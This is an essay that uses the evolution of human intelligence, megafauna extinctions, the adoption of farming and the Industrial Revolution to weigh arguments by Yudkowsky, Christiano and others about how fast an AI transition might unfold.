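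People can make changes of this size within a few generations. Horses that the Spanish had brought to the Americas reached the Great Plains in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Peoples such as the Comanche soon rebuilt their hunting, trade and warfare around riding, without any genetic change.

But human thinking was not fast at first. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, rate them about level with the tools of modern chimpanzees. Handaxes appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and toolmakers kept making them, with modest refinements, for more than a million years. Over that period tools changed about as slowly as bodies did. Something other than a large brain must have sped up the change later, and most of the arguments below depend on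 what it was.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human ancestry

Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor that lived roughly 6 or 7 million years ago. Yudkowsky says the human brain is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though the usual measurements are closer to three and a half times. The human brain has a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments, but no major new part. A few hundred thousand generations of natural selection were enough to turn an ape into a species that landed on the Moon. Selection had already acted on brains for hundreds of millions of years without producing anything comparable. Yudkowsky infers that fairly modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects, and that the same may be true of AI.

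He thinks most of the improvement was in how the brain works, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, and the change would have taken much less time if size alone had been enough. He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should then shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will buy efficient bulbs and spend less on lighting. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the extra energy.

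Yudkowsky's argument about timing is weaker. By his dates, *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*. He argues that if intelligence became steadily harder to improve, the later step should have taken longer. But nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large, and he admits he is relying on a general impression from throat shapes, tools and campfires.

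The argument also works best if selection for intelligence was roughly constant, and Yudkowsky grants that it probably was not. The more human ancestors did with their brains, the more they would have competed on intelligence. A large jump might then reflect a lot of selection rather than an easy path to intelligence. He replies that, by the formula for how mutations spread, a mutation with a tiny advantage nearly always disappears, so the ones that spread must each have given a meaningful advantage.

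This reply only partly works, because the formula concerns numbers of offspring, not ability. A tree slightly taller than its neighbours gets much more light, although the forest as a whole gets no more. Similarly, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals could have brought many more children even if each further gain in ability was getting smaller. Still, the human record shows that ability can increase greatly without a brain a hundred times larger or a new kind of organ. This is evidence against the view that each step in intelligence must take exponentially more computing power, but it doesn't show that the next step is easy.

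### What evolution was selecting for

In the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, since that is easier, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because their brains have most of what human brains have, yet they have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

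Christiano answers that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but selection had not favoured those changes earlier. Selection doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge even when their group gains a lot. A breeder who selects dogs for speed will see speed improve gradually, while coat colour, which the breeder ignores, may change completely in one litter. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve fairly smoothly.

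Conditions can also change what evolution selects for. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which a changing climate left *Homo erectus* short of food. Groups responded by driving predators away from carcasses, which was too dangerous without close cooperation and some rudimentary language. If something like this happened, communication quickly went from a minor advantage to a matter of survival. This is only a model, but it shows how the shift Christiano describes could have happened.

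Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes this reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and points out that it depends on two assumptions. The first is that simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. The second is that AI developers will not overlook equally simple improvements for long. He gave the first about a 50 per cent chance of being true and the second about 30 per cent, but stressed how rough these numbers were. His example of an oversight is AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose only the training goal and broad design of a network. They may not know which ability the network lacks, or how to train for it.

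Another of Ngo's points seems more damaging to Christiano's argument. Suppose each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly. On average, the skill passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it passes through about twenty. Each further improvement of the same size matters more than the one before, so the value of a species' culture can rise sharply as its copying steadily improves, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. Smooth improvement in what a developer measures therefore does not guarantee smooth improvement in what an AI system can do, just as water can cool smoothly and still freeze abruptly.

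Yudkowsky later replied to Christiano that brains that evolved for chipping stone and outwitting neighbours turned out to be capable of designing nuclear reactors, though evolution had not selected for that ability. He takes this as evidence that some small changes to a mind improve it in a great many areas at once, whatever the selection was for. That seems right, and Christiano's reply explains why such a change could have gone unused for so long in apes. But neither of them can use fossil evidence to settle whether AI developers would find a similar change gradually or all at once.

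The two views are also closer than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes about 20 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

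### What one brain cannot work out alone

Yudkowsky and Christiano both compare humans with chimpanzees. Much of the difference between the two species may lie in what humans learn from each other. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people dominate the planet mainly through cumulative culture, learned knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations. Carmel and colleagues contrast this with older explanations based on individual intelligence, and with a related explanation that stresses people's ability to cooperate in large groups of strangers.

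Henrich collects cases of capable people who failed to survive without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They learned to eat nardoo, a fern, but did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, probably because the unprocessed plant destroys a vitamin, and both died. A third man, John King, lived with the Yandruwandha and survived.

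A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports Henrich's view. They gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning a solution by watching somebody else. Adults would have beaten the apes at everything, but they have had many years to learn from other people's knowledge, so their lead wouldn't show how much cleverer a human brain is by itself.

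If human skills depend mostly on culture, large groups should keep more of them than small ones. In a 2004 model, Henrich assumed that most learners end up slightly worse than the expert they copy, while a few do better through luck or insight. A large group has more of these exceptional learners, and the next generation can copy them. A small group has too few to make up for the copying losses, so the skill declines. Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians made bone tools for thousands of years and then stopped, and they also stopped eating most fish.

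The Tasmanian case is disputed. People may have given up fishing because they could get more food for the same effort in other ways, and some comparisons of foraging societies find that climate predicts the variety of tools better than population does. The laboratory evidence is clearer. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, players learned to make arrowheads and fishing nets from earlier players' designs, and larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net design. But a game lasting about an hour cannot show what happened over 10,000 years. Group size probably matters, but how much is unclear.

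Culture weakens Yudkowsky's inference, because if the Moon landing is mostly the result of billions of people pooling their knowledge, it is weaker evidence of what a better individual brain can do. Being able to accumulate knowledge might also be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case AI could not repeat the gain. Yudkowsky argues that culture needs the right kind of brain, since he doubts that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would understand algebra even after a million years. He also suspects that humans are barely past the threshold, since people share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy a skill exactly. He admits that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, but then it is hard to explain why printing, which came long after speech and writing, had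 such large effects.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison between evolution and AI training. A chimpanzee learns a great deal in its life, but nearly all of it is lost when it dies. Culture let humans keep what they had learned, and progress sped up. AI training already stores what the system learns, and developers can copy it, so AI does not face this obstacle. Language models also start with a huge store of human writing, so they are not in the position of an ape that has yet to acquire culture.

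Pope's objection is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, but it doesn't rule out a jump by another. Henrich's explanation is also compatible with part of Yudkowsky's conclusion, because human ancestors had to become good enough at copying before culture could build up. If a small change in the brain made that possible, it had enormous consequences without making any individual a genius.

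### Did modern behaviour appear suddenly?

For much of the twentieth century, the archaeological record seemed to show that the change was sudden. In Europe, cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments and many new kinds of tool appear within a few thousand years, starting around 45,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change had altered the brain about 50,000 years ago and perhaps made modern language possible. That would have been an ideal example of a small change with sudden effects.

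In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against this view, saying that archaeologists had wrongly generalised from Europe to all of humanity. Most of the supposedly new behaviours appeared tens of thousands of years earlier in Africa, at different times and places, over a period that began 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Later discoveries have mostly supported their argument.

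| Approximate date | Place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | Olorgesailie, Kenya | Pigments, and obsidian from tens of kilometres away |
| 165,000 years ago | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | Shellfish remains and worked pigment |
| 140,000 years ago or more | Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | Shell beads |
| 100,000 to 70,000 years ago | Blombos Cave, South Africa | Kits for making paint, and later engraved patterns |
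| Over 50,000 years ago | Sulawesi, Indonesia | Cave paintings |
| From about 45,000 years ago | Europe | Ornaments, then carved figures and cave paintings |

Some of these behaviours also vanished from a region for thousands of years before returning. This is hard to explain on Klein's account, because a genetic improvement should not disappear and come back. It better fits Henrich's model, in which small, scattered groups keep losing skills. Neanderthals also used pigments and ornaments, although archaeologists dispute some of the dates.

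Gabora and Smith accept much of the African evidence but still think there was a real mental transition, with modern behaviour appearing in Africa between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. They propose that an earlier change, over 2 million years ago, let human ancestors call up memories at will and string thoughts together, and that the later transition let people switch between focused reasoning and free association. In their computer simulation, agents invented actions and copied their neighbours' best ones. The ability to switch improved results only when the agents could already string thoughts together. The simulation shows that the order of two mental changes can matter, but not that either change happened in human history.

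They also warn that archaeological evidence may make a quick change look gradual, because new behaviour takes time to spread and most traces of it perish. So the scattered African finds do not prove that every underlying change was slow, though they do remove the main evidence that it was sudden. The date of the transition also depends on what one counts. Hanson, in a blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, puts it at about 2 million years ago, forty times as long ago as Klein's genetic change.

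The European record looks abrupt because modern humans arrived there with a culture that their ancestors had built up gradually in Africa. For the Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years, the change was quick. They were gone by about 40,000 years ago, apart from the small share of their DNA that many people still carry.

### The large animals

Other species had even less warning. People reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago most of its large animals were extinct, including *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed over two tonnes. The Americas lost mammoths, giant ground sloths and many others, mostly between 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, after people had spread there. According to a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, Australia lost nearly 90% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals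 weighing more than 44 kilograms, South America more than 80%, North America about 70% and Africa only about 20%. African animals had lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years as those ancestors slowly became better hunters.

Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to climate. In the Americas, the extinctions coincided with rapid warming at the end of the last ice age, and in Australia few sites have evidence of people killing the largest animals. But these animals had survived many earlier swings in climate. Ground sloths survived in Cuba and Hispaniola for thousands of years after they died out on the mainland, and disappeared around the time people arrived. Climate probably made some populations more vulnerable, but it is hard to believe that so many would have died out without people.

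The hunters need not have noticed that they were driving large animals to extinction. These animals breed slowly, so killing slightly more than are born is enough to wipe them out eventually. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year loses less than a fifth of its members over a hunter's 20 working years, but after 700 years fewer than one in a thousand are left. Each generation of hunters lived much as their parents had, and nobody had to intend the extinction or be hostile to the animals.

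This complicates Christiano's case for a smooth transition. He expects AI to become smoothly more useful to the people who build and buy it. A transition that is smooth by that measure can still be sudden for anyone whose interests the measure leaves out, as the growth of human skill was for *Diprotodon*.

New Zealand is the clearest case, because people settled it only in the thirteenth century and no great change of climate helps explain the extinctions. Nine species of moa, flightless birds the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms, died out within about 200 years. Moa took years to mature, so this period covered perhaps twenty generations. By the formula for mutations, even an inherited wariness of people that let its carriers leave 30 per cent more offspring would have needed more than seventy generations to spread through a population of 50,000 birds.

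## The adoption of farming

The people who hunted the moa also grew sweet potatoes, which their ancestors had brought to New Zealand. By then, most of humanity had lived on crops and livestock for thousands of years. Farming best shows what an equilibrium in history could be, because Thomas Malthus published a theory in 1798 that describes this equilibrium, and later economists turned it into equations.

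### The Malthusian equilibrium

Suppose a society has a fixed amount of land. Extra workers produce more food, but each adds less than the one before, because they have to crowd onto the same fields or clear worse ones. A simple formula for this is

y = A·N^(−α)

Here *y* is income per person, *A* is the level of technology, *N* is the population, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly crowding lowers income. The theory also assumes that the population grows when income is above subsistence, because more children survive, and shrinks when income is below it. Subsistence here means the income at which births and deaths balance, which may be well above starvation.

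Take α = 0.5 and a population of 1 million living at subsistence, with income set at 1. Then let some invention double *A*.

| Situation | Technology (A) | Population in millions (N) | Income per person (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Population has doubled | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Population has quadrupled | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Same population, old technology | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

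Income doubles at first, but the population then grows until there are four times as many people, each as poor as before. This is an equilibrium because the society returns to it after a disturbance. If a plague kills half of the 4 million people, the survivors' income rises to 1.41, more of their children live, and the population grows back to 4 million as income falls to 1. Population and total output can therefore grow for thousands of years, as they did in the farming era, while income per person keeps returning to the same level.

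*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) treats farming as one large rise in *A* followed by a long series of smaller ones. On this view, farming made societies much larger, but population growth continued to absorb every improvement until industrialisation. The Malthusian model by itself therefore gives no reason to call farming a phase transition.

A better reason is that dense settlement supported smiths, scribes and rulers who grew no food, and probably sped up invention. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* describes a model by the economist Ronald Lee in which a larger population improves technology but also crowds the land. A society in this model can have several equilibria, and may move between them smoothly or in a jump.

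### Evidence from 1500 and from the plague

If the model is right, places with better technology before industrialisation should have had more people, but not richer people. This is hard to test directly because a dense population may have caused better technology rather than resulted from it. Ashraf and Galor therefore compared countries by how long ago their inhabitants had taken up farming, since an early start usually led to better technology later.

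In their figures for 1500, a country that had farmed for 1 per cent longer had about 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre, but only 0.16 per cent more income per person, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Farming for twice as long went with about 2.5 times the density and 12 per cent more income. The density result also held when they used only the differences in timing that came from the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for farming in each region.

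The result for income is less certain. Ashraf and Galor had income figures for only 31 countries in 1500 and fewer for earlier dates, so the true difference could easily be a third instead of 12 per cent, though even a third is small compared with the difference in density.

The population figures are a bigger problem. They come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows that many of the figures have little evidence behind them. For every date before 1900, for example, the atlas gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran. McEvedy and Jones often guessed a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, so any link the economists find between technology and density may partly reflect that assumption.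 The atlas also gives many populations only for whole regions. Ashraf and Galor divided these among modern countries by assuming that density was the same throughout each region, and about three-quarters of their countries in the Americas have figures calculated this way.

England has much better records, and its plagues come close to a natural experiment. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and later epidemics halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. From the change in wages across the Black Death, they estimate α at about 0.7. With that value, a doubling of technology would eventually multiply the population by 2.7 rather than four.

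This is good evidence that the equilibrium existed, at least in one farming country, but the pull towards it was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and that after a plague the population needed more than a century to recover half its loss. Several generations could live well above subsistence in the meantime. A Malthusian equilibrium is therefore better understood as a level that a society slowly drifts towards than as a description of how people lived in any given year.

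### Many slow beginnings

People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, according to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food. These regions include the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East (wheat and barley), China (rice and millet) and Mexico (maize). The oldest domesticated cereals date from about 11,000 to 12,000 years ago, around the end of the last ice age.

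The adoption of farming looks more like a phase transition, such as water freezing, than most of history does. As far as anyone knows, humans lived through earlier warm periods without farming, but after the last ice age they began it separately in many places within several thousand years. A shared condition probably made farming possible. The warmer, steadier climate is the obvious candidate, but it cannot be the whole explanation because earlier warm periods did not have the same result. *Human-Plant Coevolution* lists population growth, social competition and changes in thinking among the other proposals, and says that why and how farming began is still elusive.

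Farming developed slowly in each place where it began. About 14,000 years ago, people at Jeftelik in western Syria were cutting wild cereals with sickles, but these were a small part of a varied diet. The ears of wild barley break apart when ripe and scatter their seeds. A few mutant plants keep their seeds on the stalk, and harvesters who sowed part of what they gathered would have unintentionally sown a larger share of these seeds than grew in the wild. Eventually nearly all the barley in the fields kept its seeds on the stalk and could hardly spread without people.

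Under strong selection, a cereal can go through this change in fewer than ten human generations. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture* puts the actual time at up to 2,000 years, and *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture (5th–10th century AD)* puts it at several millennia. One likely reason is that people still gathered wild plants and did not depend on their fields. In what are now Pakistan and northern India, about 4,500 years, or some 180 generations, passed between the first crops and the time when most people lived by farming, so hardly anyone could have noticed a transition.

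### Shorter people and longer hours

When archaeologists compare skeletons from before and after the adoption of farming, they usually find that people became shorter and had more signs of bone disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews these studies and notes some places where height did not fall, or even rose for a while. It attributes the decline in health mainly to a narrower diet, the risk of famine and the infections that spread in permanent villages. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They found that growth was stunted after farming arrived and recovered gradually over 6,000 years.

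Smaller bodies do not prove that people were worse off in every way. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that farmers' bodies may have put energy into having more children or fighting disease instead of growing, though infection and frequent pregnancy are burdens too. In Europe, many of the first farmers were immigrants, so some of the difference in height may have been inherited. But ancestry is unlikely to explain most of the pattern, because similar declines occurred in North Africa and North America.

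Farmers may also have worked longer for their food than foragers. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, used records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools to estimate how many calories people got from an hour's work. After counting the time spent grinding and husking grain, and allowing for seed and storage losses, he put the average at 1,041 kilocalories an hour for farming and 1,662 for foraging. At those rates, a household that needed 10,000 kilocalories a day would have had to work 9.6 hours as farmers and 6 hours as foragers. Allowing for bad harvests and the wait between sowing and eating made farming look slightly worse.

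Recent farmers and foragers are imperfect evidence about ancient ones, but most of the differences Bowles lists should make farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have had metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection. In one comparison, 46 per cent of a wild einkorn wheat harvest was edible, but 76 per cent of a modern domesticated one was. Recent foragers mostly live on poor land because farmers took the rich coasts and river valleys.

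Bowles's foraging average comes from only a handful of widely differing cases, and one of his two statistical tests leaves some doubt about whether the gap is real. He measured cereals, and other early crops such as squash may have given better returns. His figures are decent evidence against the idea that farming spread because it made life easier, but they do not show that foragers everywhere were better off.

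### Why farming spread anyway

Bowles separates the question of why anyone started farming, which is easier to answer, from the question of why farmers came to outnumber foragers. Foragers who considered sowing a little barley would have compared it with their least productive tasks, such as collecting tiny seeds, rather than with foraging as a whole. A little farming could therefore make sense even if farming yielded less per hour than foraging on average. This reasoning does not explain why people went further, because a family that gave up its least productive foraging first would be left with the most productive, which was harder for farming to beat.

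Faster population growth probably explains much of the rest. Farming produced less food per hour of work than foraging but far more per hectare, so the same land could feed more people. Settled women could also have babies closer together, because they didn't have to carry small children from camp to camp. Suppose that farming couples raised an average of 2.1 children who became parents themselves, and foraging couples 2.0. Nobody would notice the difference, but after 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, there would be over eleven times as many farmers as at the start and no more foragers. Bowles adds that farmers had stores and livestock worth stealing, which gave them more reason to invest in weapons that they could then use against their neighbours.

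Ancient DNA supports this account for Europe, where farming arrived largely with migrants. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was genetically closer to southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived there at about the same time. Some foragers joined farming communities and had children there. Others took up a few crops and went on hunting and fishing for centuries, but farmers eventually held the land over most of the world.

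The last row of the table shows why farmers could not easily go back. If 4 million people return to the technology that once supported 1 million, their income falls to half of subsistence, and three-quarters of them have to die or leave. Each generation of farmers inherited a population enlarged by earlier generations, and often woods and herds too depleted to live on. Some groups did abandon farming. By the early nineteenth century the Cheyenne had left their fields on the edge of the Great Plains to hunt bison on horseback. But they were a small group with plenty of bison to hunt, an alternative the farmers of the Nile valley did not have.

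The costs may also have arrived late. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models a farming society that settles empty land. People have more food than they need, sometimes for a long time, and their birth and death rates show no sign of trouble ahead. When the land fills up, hunger quickly raises deaths and reduces births, and life then stays hard indefinitely. The model may describe some migrants into new territory well, but the skeletons suggest that in many regions farmers' health suffered from early on.

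### What carries over to AI

Families could decide whether to sow a field, but nobody decided whether the world should have the villages, landlords and epidemics that came with farming. Companies adopt AI in a similar way. Each firm may be right to give an AI system the task its staff do worst, but nobody decides whether an economy that depends on AI would be better than one that doesn't. Good results from each decision are therefore weak evidence about whether their combined result will be good.

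How hard it would be to give up AI depends on what comes to rely on it. A company that drops a chatbot loses some convenience. A society that ran its hospitals, food supply and defences with AI, and had stopped training people for this work, would be closer to the position of the farmers, who could not have fed themselves by foraging however well they were trained. But that society could still train people again within a generation.

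The adoption of farming shows that a transition can be slow, but it is poor evidence that the AI transition will be. The pace of farming's adoption depended on how fast crops evolved and people had children, and neither limits software. AI could even make the Malthusian mechanism faster, with computer chips and electricity as the limiting resources instead of land. If copies of an AI system could do most jobs, any pay above the cost of running a copy would lead to more copies, until pay fell to that cost. This could take months or years instead of centuries, depending on how quickly people or machines could build chips and power stations. Hanson predicted this for his copied brains, and anyone who competed with them for work would have to accept the same pay.

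Declining to take part may not protect people much either. Foragers who never farmed may have stayed taller and worked shorter hours than neighbouring farmers, but they still lost most of their land.

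## The Industrial Revolution

Malthus published his theory shortly before it stopped being true of England. Between 1740 and 1860, the population of England grew from 6 million to almost 20 million. In the farming era, growth on that scale would have pushed wages far down, but English wages were higher in 1860 than in 1740. Income per person kept rising afterwards, in Britain and later in much of the world. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760. Economists have measured it better than any earlier transition, so it is a good test of whether a new era needs a sudden cause.

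### How a slow build-up can end an equilibrium

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe stagnation, industrialisation and modern growth with a single set of equations, an approach that Galor later called unified growth theory. Its central equation is

g = g(e, N)

Here *g* is the rate at which technology improves from one generation to the next, *e* is how much schooling the present workers had, and *N* is the population. More people have more ideas and spread them faster, and educated people are more likely to improve on existing methods, so *g* rises with both *N* and *e*.

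Schooling also depends on *g*. Children can learn unchanging farming methods by watching their parents, but when methods change quickly, much of what parents know goes out of date, and schooling helps children to cope. In the model, parents therefore give their children no schooling until *g* passes a threshold, and more as *g* rises beyond it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 5 per cent a generation and that without schooling technology improves by 1 per cent a generation for every 10 million people. In a society of 10 million, technology and population then both grow by 1 per cent in a generation, and income per person stays the same. After about 80 generations, or 2,000 years, there are 50 million people and technology is improving by 5 per cent a generation, but income and schooling still haven't changed. Soon afterwards a few parents start to pay for schooling.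 Their children speed up progress, which leads more parents to pay.

The shift to growth needs no outside shock. Once the population is large enough, the stagnant equilibrium no longer exists, just as liquid water is no longer stable below its freezing point. At intermediate population sizes, both stagnation and growth are stable, so a stagnant society stays stagnant unless a burst of education or invention pushes it into growth. Water can similarly stay liquid a little below its freezing point. Galor and Weil mention the possibility of two stable states but do not pursue it.

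Faster progress affects family size in two opposite ways. It raises incomes, so parents can afford more children, but it also makes schooling more worthwhile, so parents spend more on each child and have fewer. At first the income effect is stronger, and population growth speeds up. In the model, once families are well above subsistence, extra income no longer leads them to have more children, while the reward for schooling keeps rising. Births then fall, and most of the growth in output raises income per person.

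European history followed roughly this order. Western Europe's population grew about two-thirds as fast as its output between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth as fast between 1929 and 1990. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Annual births per 1,000 English women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

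The model fits the start of industrialisation less well. The early cotton mills opened when English children got very little schooling, and Galor and Weil accept that some of the new technology favoured unskilled workers. French families began having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, before France had much industry. If population size had determined which country industrialised first, China should have done so before Britain. Collins, in *Galor’s Unified Growth Theory*, finds the theory coherent but suspects that such models are meant to explain too much. That seems a fair criticism of the proposed causes, but it does not affect the mathematical point that a feedback can be too weak to notice for thousands of years and then become dominant, even though everything that feeds it has grown smoothly.

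### A way of producing without land

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) gets a similar result without relying on schooling. In its model, people can produce the same goods either with land, labour and capital (tools, machines and buildings) or with labour and capital alone. At first the landless method is too expensive to use, so a growing population crowds the land and living standards stagnate. Technical progress eventually makes the landless method profitable. Population growth then matters much less for income, because people can add capital as their numbers grow, whereas the supply of land is fixed.

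If the landless method starts out twice as expensive as the old one, and its relative cost falls by 0.5 per cent a year, nobody uses it for almost 140 years, and it leaves no trace in records of output. Then it becomes cheaper than the old method and spreads, although it is improving no faster than before. Hansen and Prescott conclude that the transition was inevitable as long as productivity kept growing, and that it required no change in the structure of the economy.

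However, a method that nobody uses does not normally improve, and the model simply assumes that this one does. Steam power improved because it found a small market early. Thomas Newcomen's engines, introduced in 1712, burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. According to a presentation on the Bank of England's website, steam eventually had a large cumulative effect but contributed little before 1830.

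Before coal, nearly all energy came from land, as food for people, fodder for animals or wood from forests. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley of how this changed in England and Wales:

| Year | Total energy use (petajoules) | Coal (petajoules) | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 7 | 11% |
| 1700 | 169 | 84 | 50% |
| 1750 | 231 | 141 | 61% |
| 1800 | 517 | 409 | 79% |
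| 1850 | 1,835 | 1,689 | 92% |

Coal supplied half of the energy in 1700, long before the factories. Coal use grew faster after 1750, but it is hard to pick a year when the change began.

As land became less important, population growth lowered wages less. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling the population would have cut wages by about 38 per cent before 1760 and by about 27 per cent in 1860, once employers had adjusted their buildings and tools. Wages were still pulled towards a Malthusian equilibrium, but that equilibrium had risen so far that by 1860 it was more than five times the actual wage. In *The Race Between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills estimate that the English population could grow by 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without lowering real wages, and by 1.5 per cent a year afterwards. The same population growth now had a different effect on wages, which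 is clear evidence of a new regime.

### How abrupt was it?

Historians used to describe the Industrial Revolution as sudden. In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to the two decades after 1783, and in 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the growth estimates, with Crafts putting the rate for those years at about 0.5 per cent. Earlier work had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. Slower growth after 1760 also implied that Britain was already fairly rich by then, so some of the growth must have come earlier.

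In a 2015 book that extended the record back to 1270, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found that income per person grew by about 0.2 per cent a year in England up to 1700, and by just under 0.5 per cent a year in Britain from then until 1870. At those rates, income per person doubles in about 350 and 145 years respectively. But income per person can rise without better production methods, as it did after the Black Death.

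Bouscasse and colleagues therefore tried to isolate productivity, meaning how much people produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. They looked for periods when wages were higher than the size of the population would predict. They found no productivity growth before 1600, then growth per decade of about 2 per cent from 1600 to 1800 and about 5 per cent from 1810 to 1860. These figures are not settled, because an older series by Gregory Clark implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

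The estimated size of the jump in productivity growth around 1810 depends on how important land is assumed to be in production. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate growth after 1800 at 16 per cent a decade if land stayed as important as before. If its importance fell, they estimate 5 per cent and count much of the remaining growth as a change in the structure of the economy. They also fixed the 1810 break in advance, but estimated the date of the earlier one from the data. Their work is therefore better evidence for a change around 1600 than for one in 1810 specifically.

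These changes were slow relative to a human lifetime. An essay from the think tank R Street describes an imaginary English labourer who was born in 1760 and died in 1820. He had heard of steam engines but still dug ditches as he always had. On the Crafts–Harley figures, output per worker rose by about a quarter in those 60 years, and a few bad harvests could easily have kept him from noticing.

The same growth looks abrupt on a scale of millennia. On a metre-wide chart of the 12,000 years since the first crops, the period from 1760 to 1900, when British output per worker nearly tripled, takes up about 12 millimetres. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”* (2017), points out that before 1800 an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning. Since about 1750, economic change has been large enough to dominate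 the history of a single century. The gradualists are right about the speed of the change, but they haven't shown that it was ordinary. Growth of 1 per cent is unremarkable in any one year, but it had never before continued for two centuries.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Historians still disagree about why Britain industrialised first. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour and burned fuel. Others give more credit to institutions, especially Parliament's limits on the monarchy after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Joel Mokyr emphasises useful knowledge and the habit among scientists and craftsmen of sharing and testing what they knew.

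A well-informed person in 1700 could have seen all these conditions in England, but also elsewhere. The Dutch had high wages, secure property and excellent scientists. Song China had burned coal and made iron on a large scale between the tenth and thirteenth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues list both, along with ancient Greece, Rome and the Islamic golden age, among the golden ages that economic historians call efflorescences. In their model, modest productivity growth can keep wages high for centuries before they fall back. Anyone who noticed England's growth in 1700 would have had good reason to expect it to fade too.

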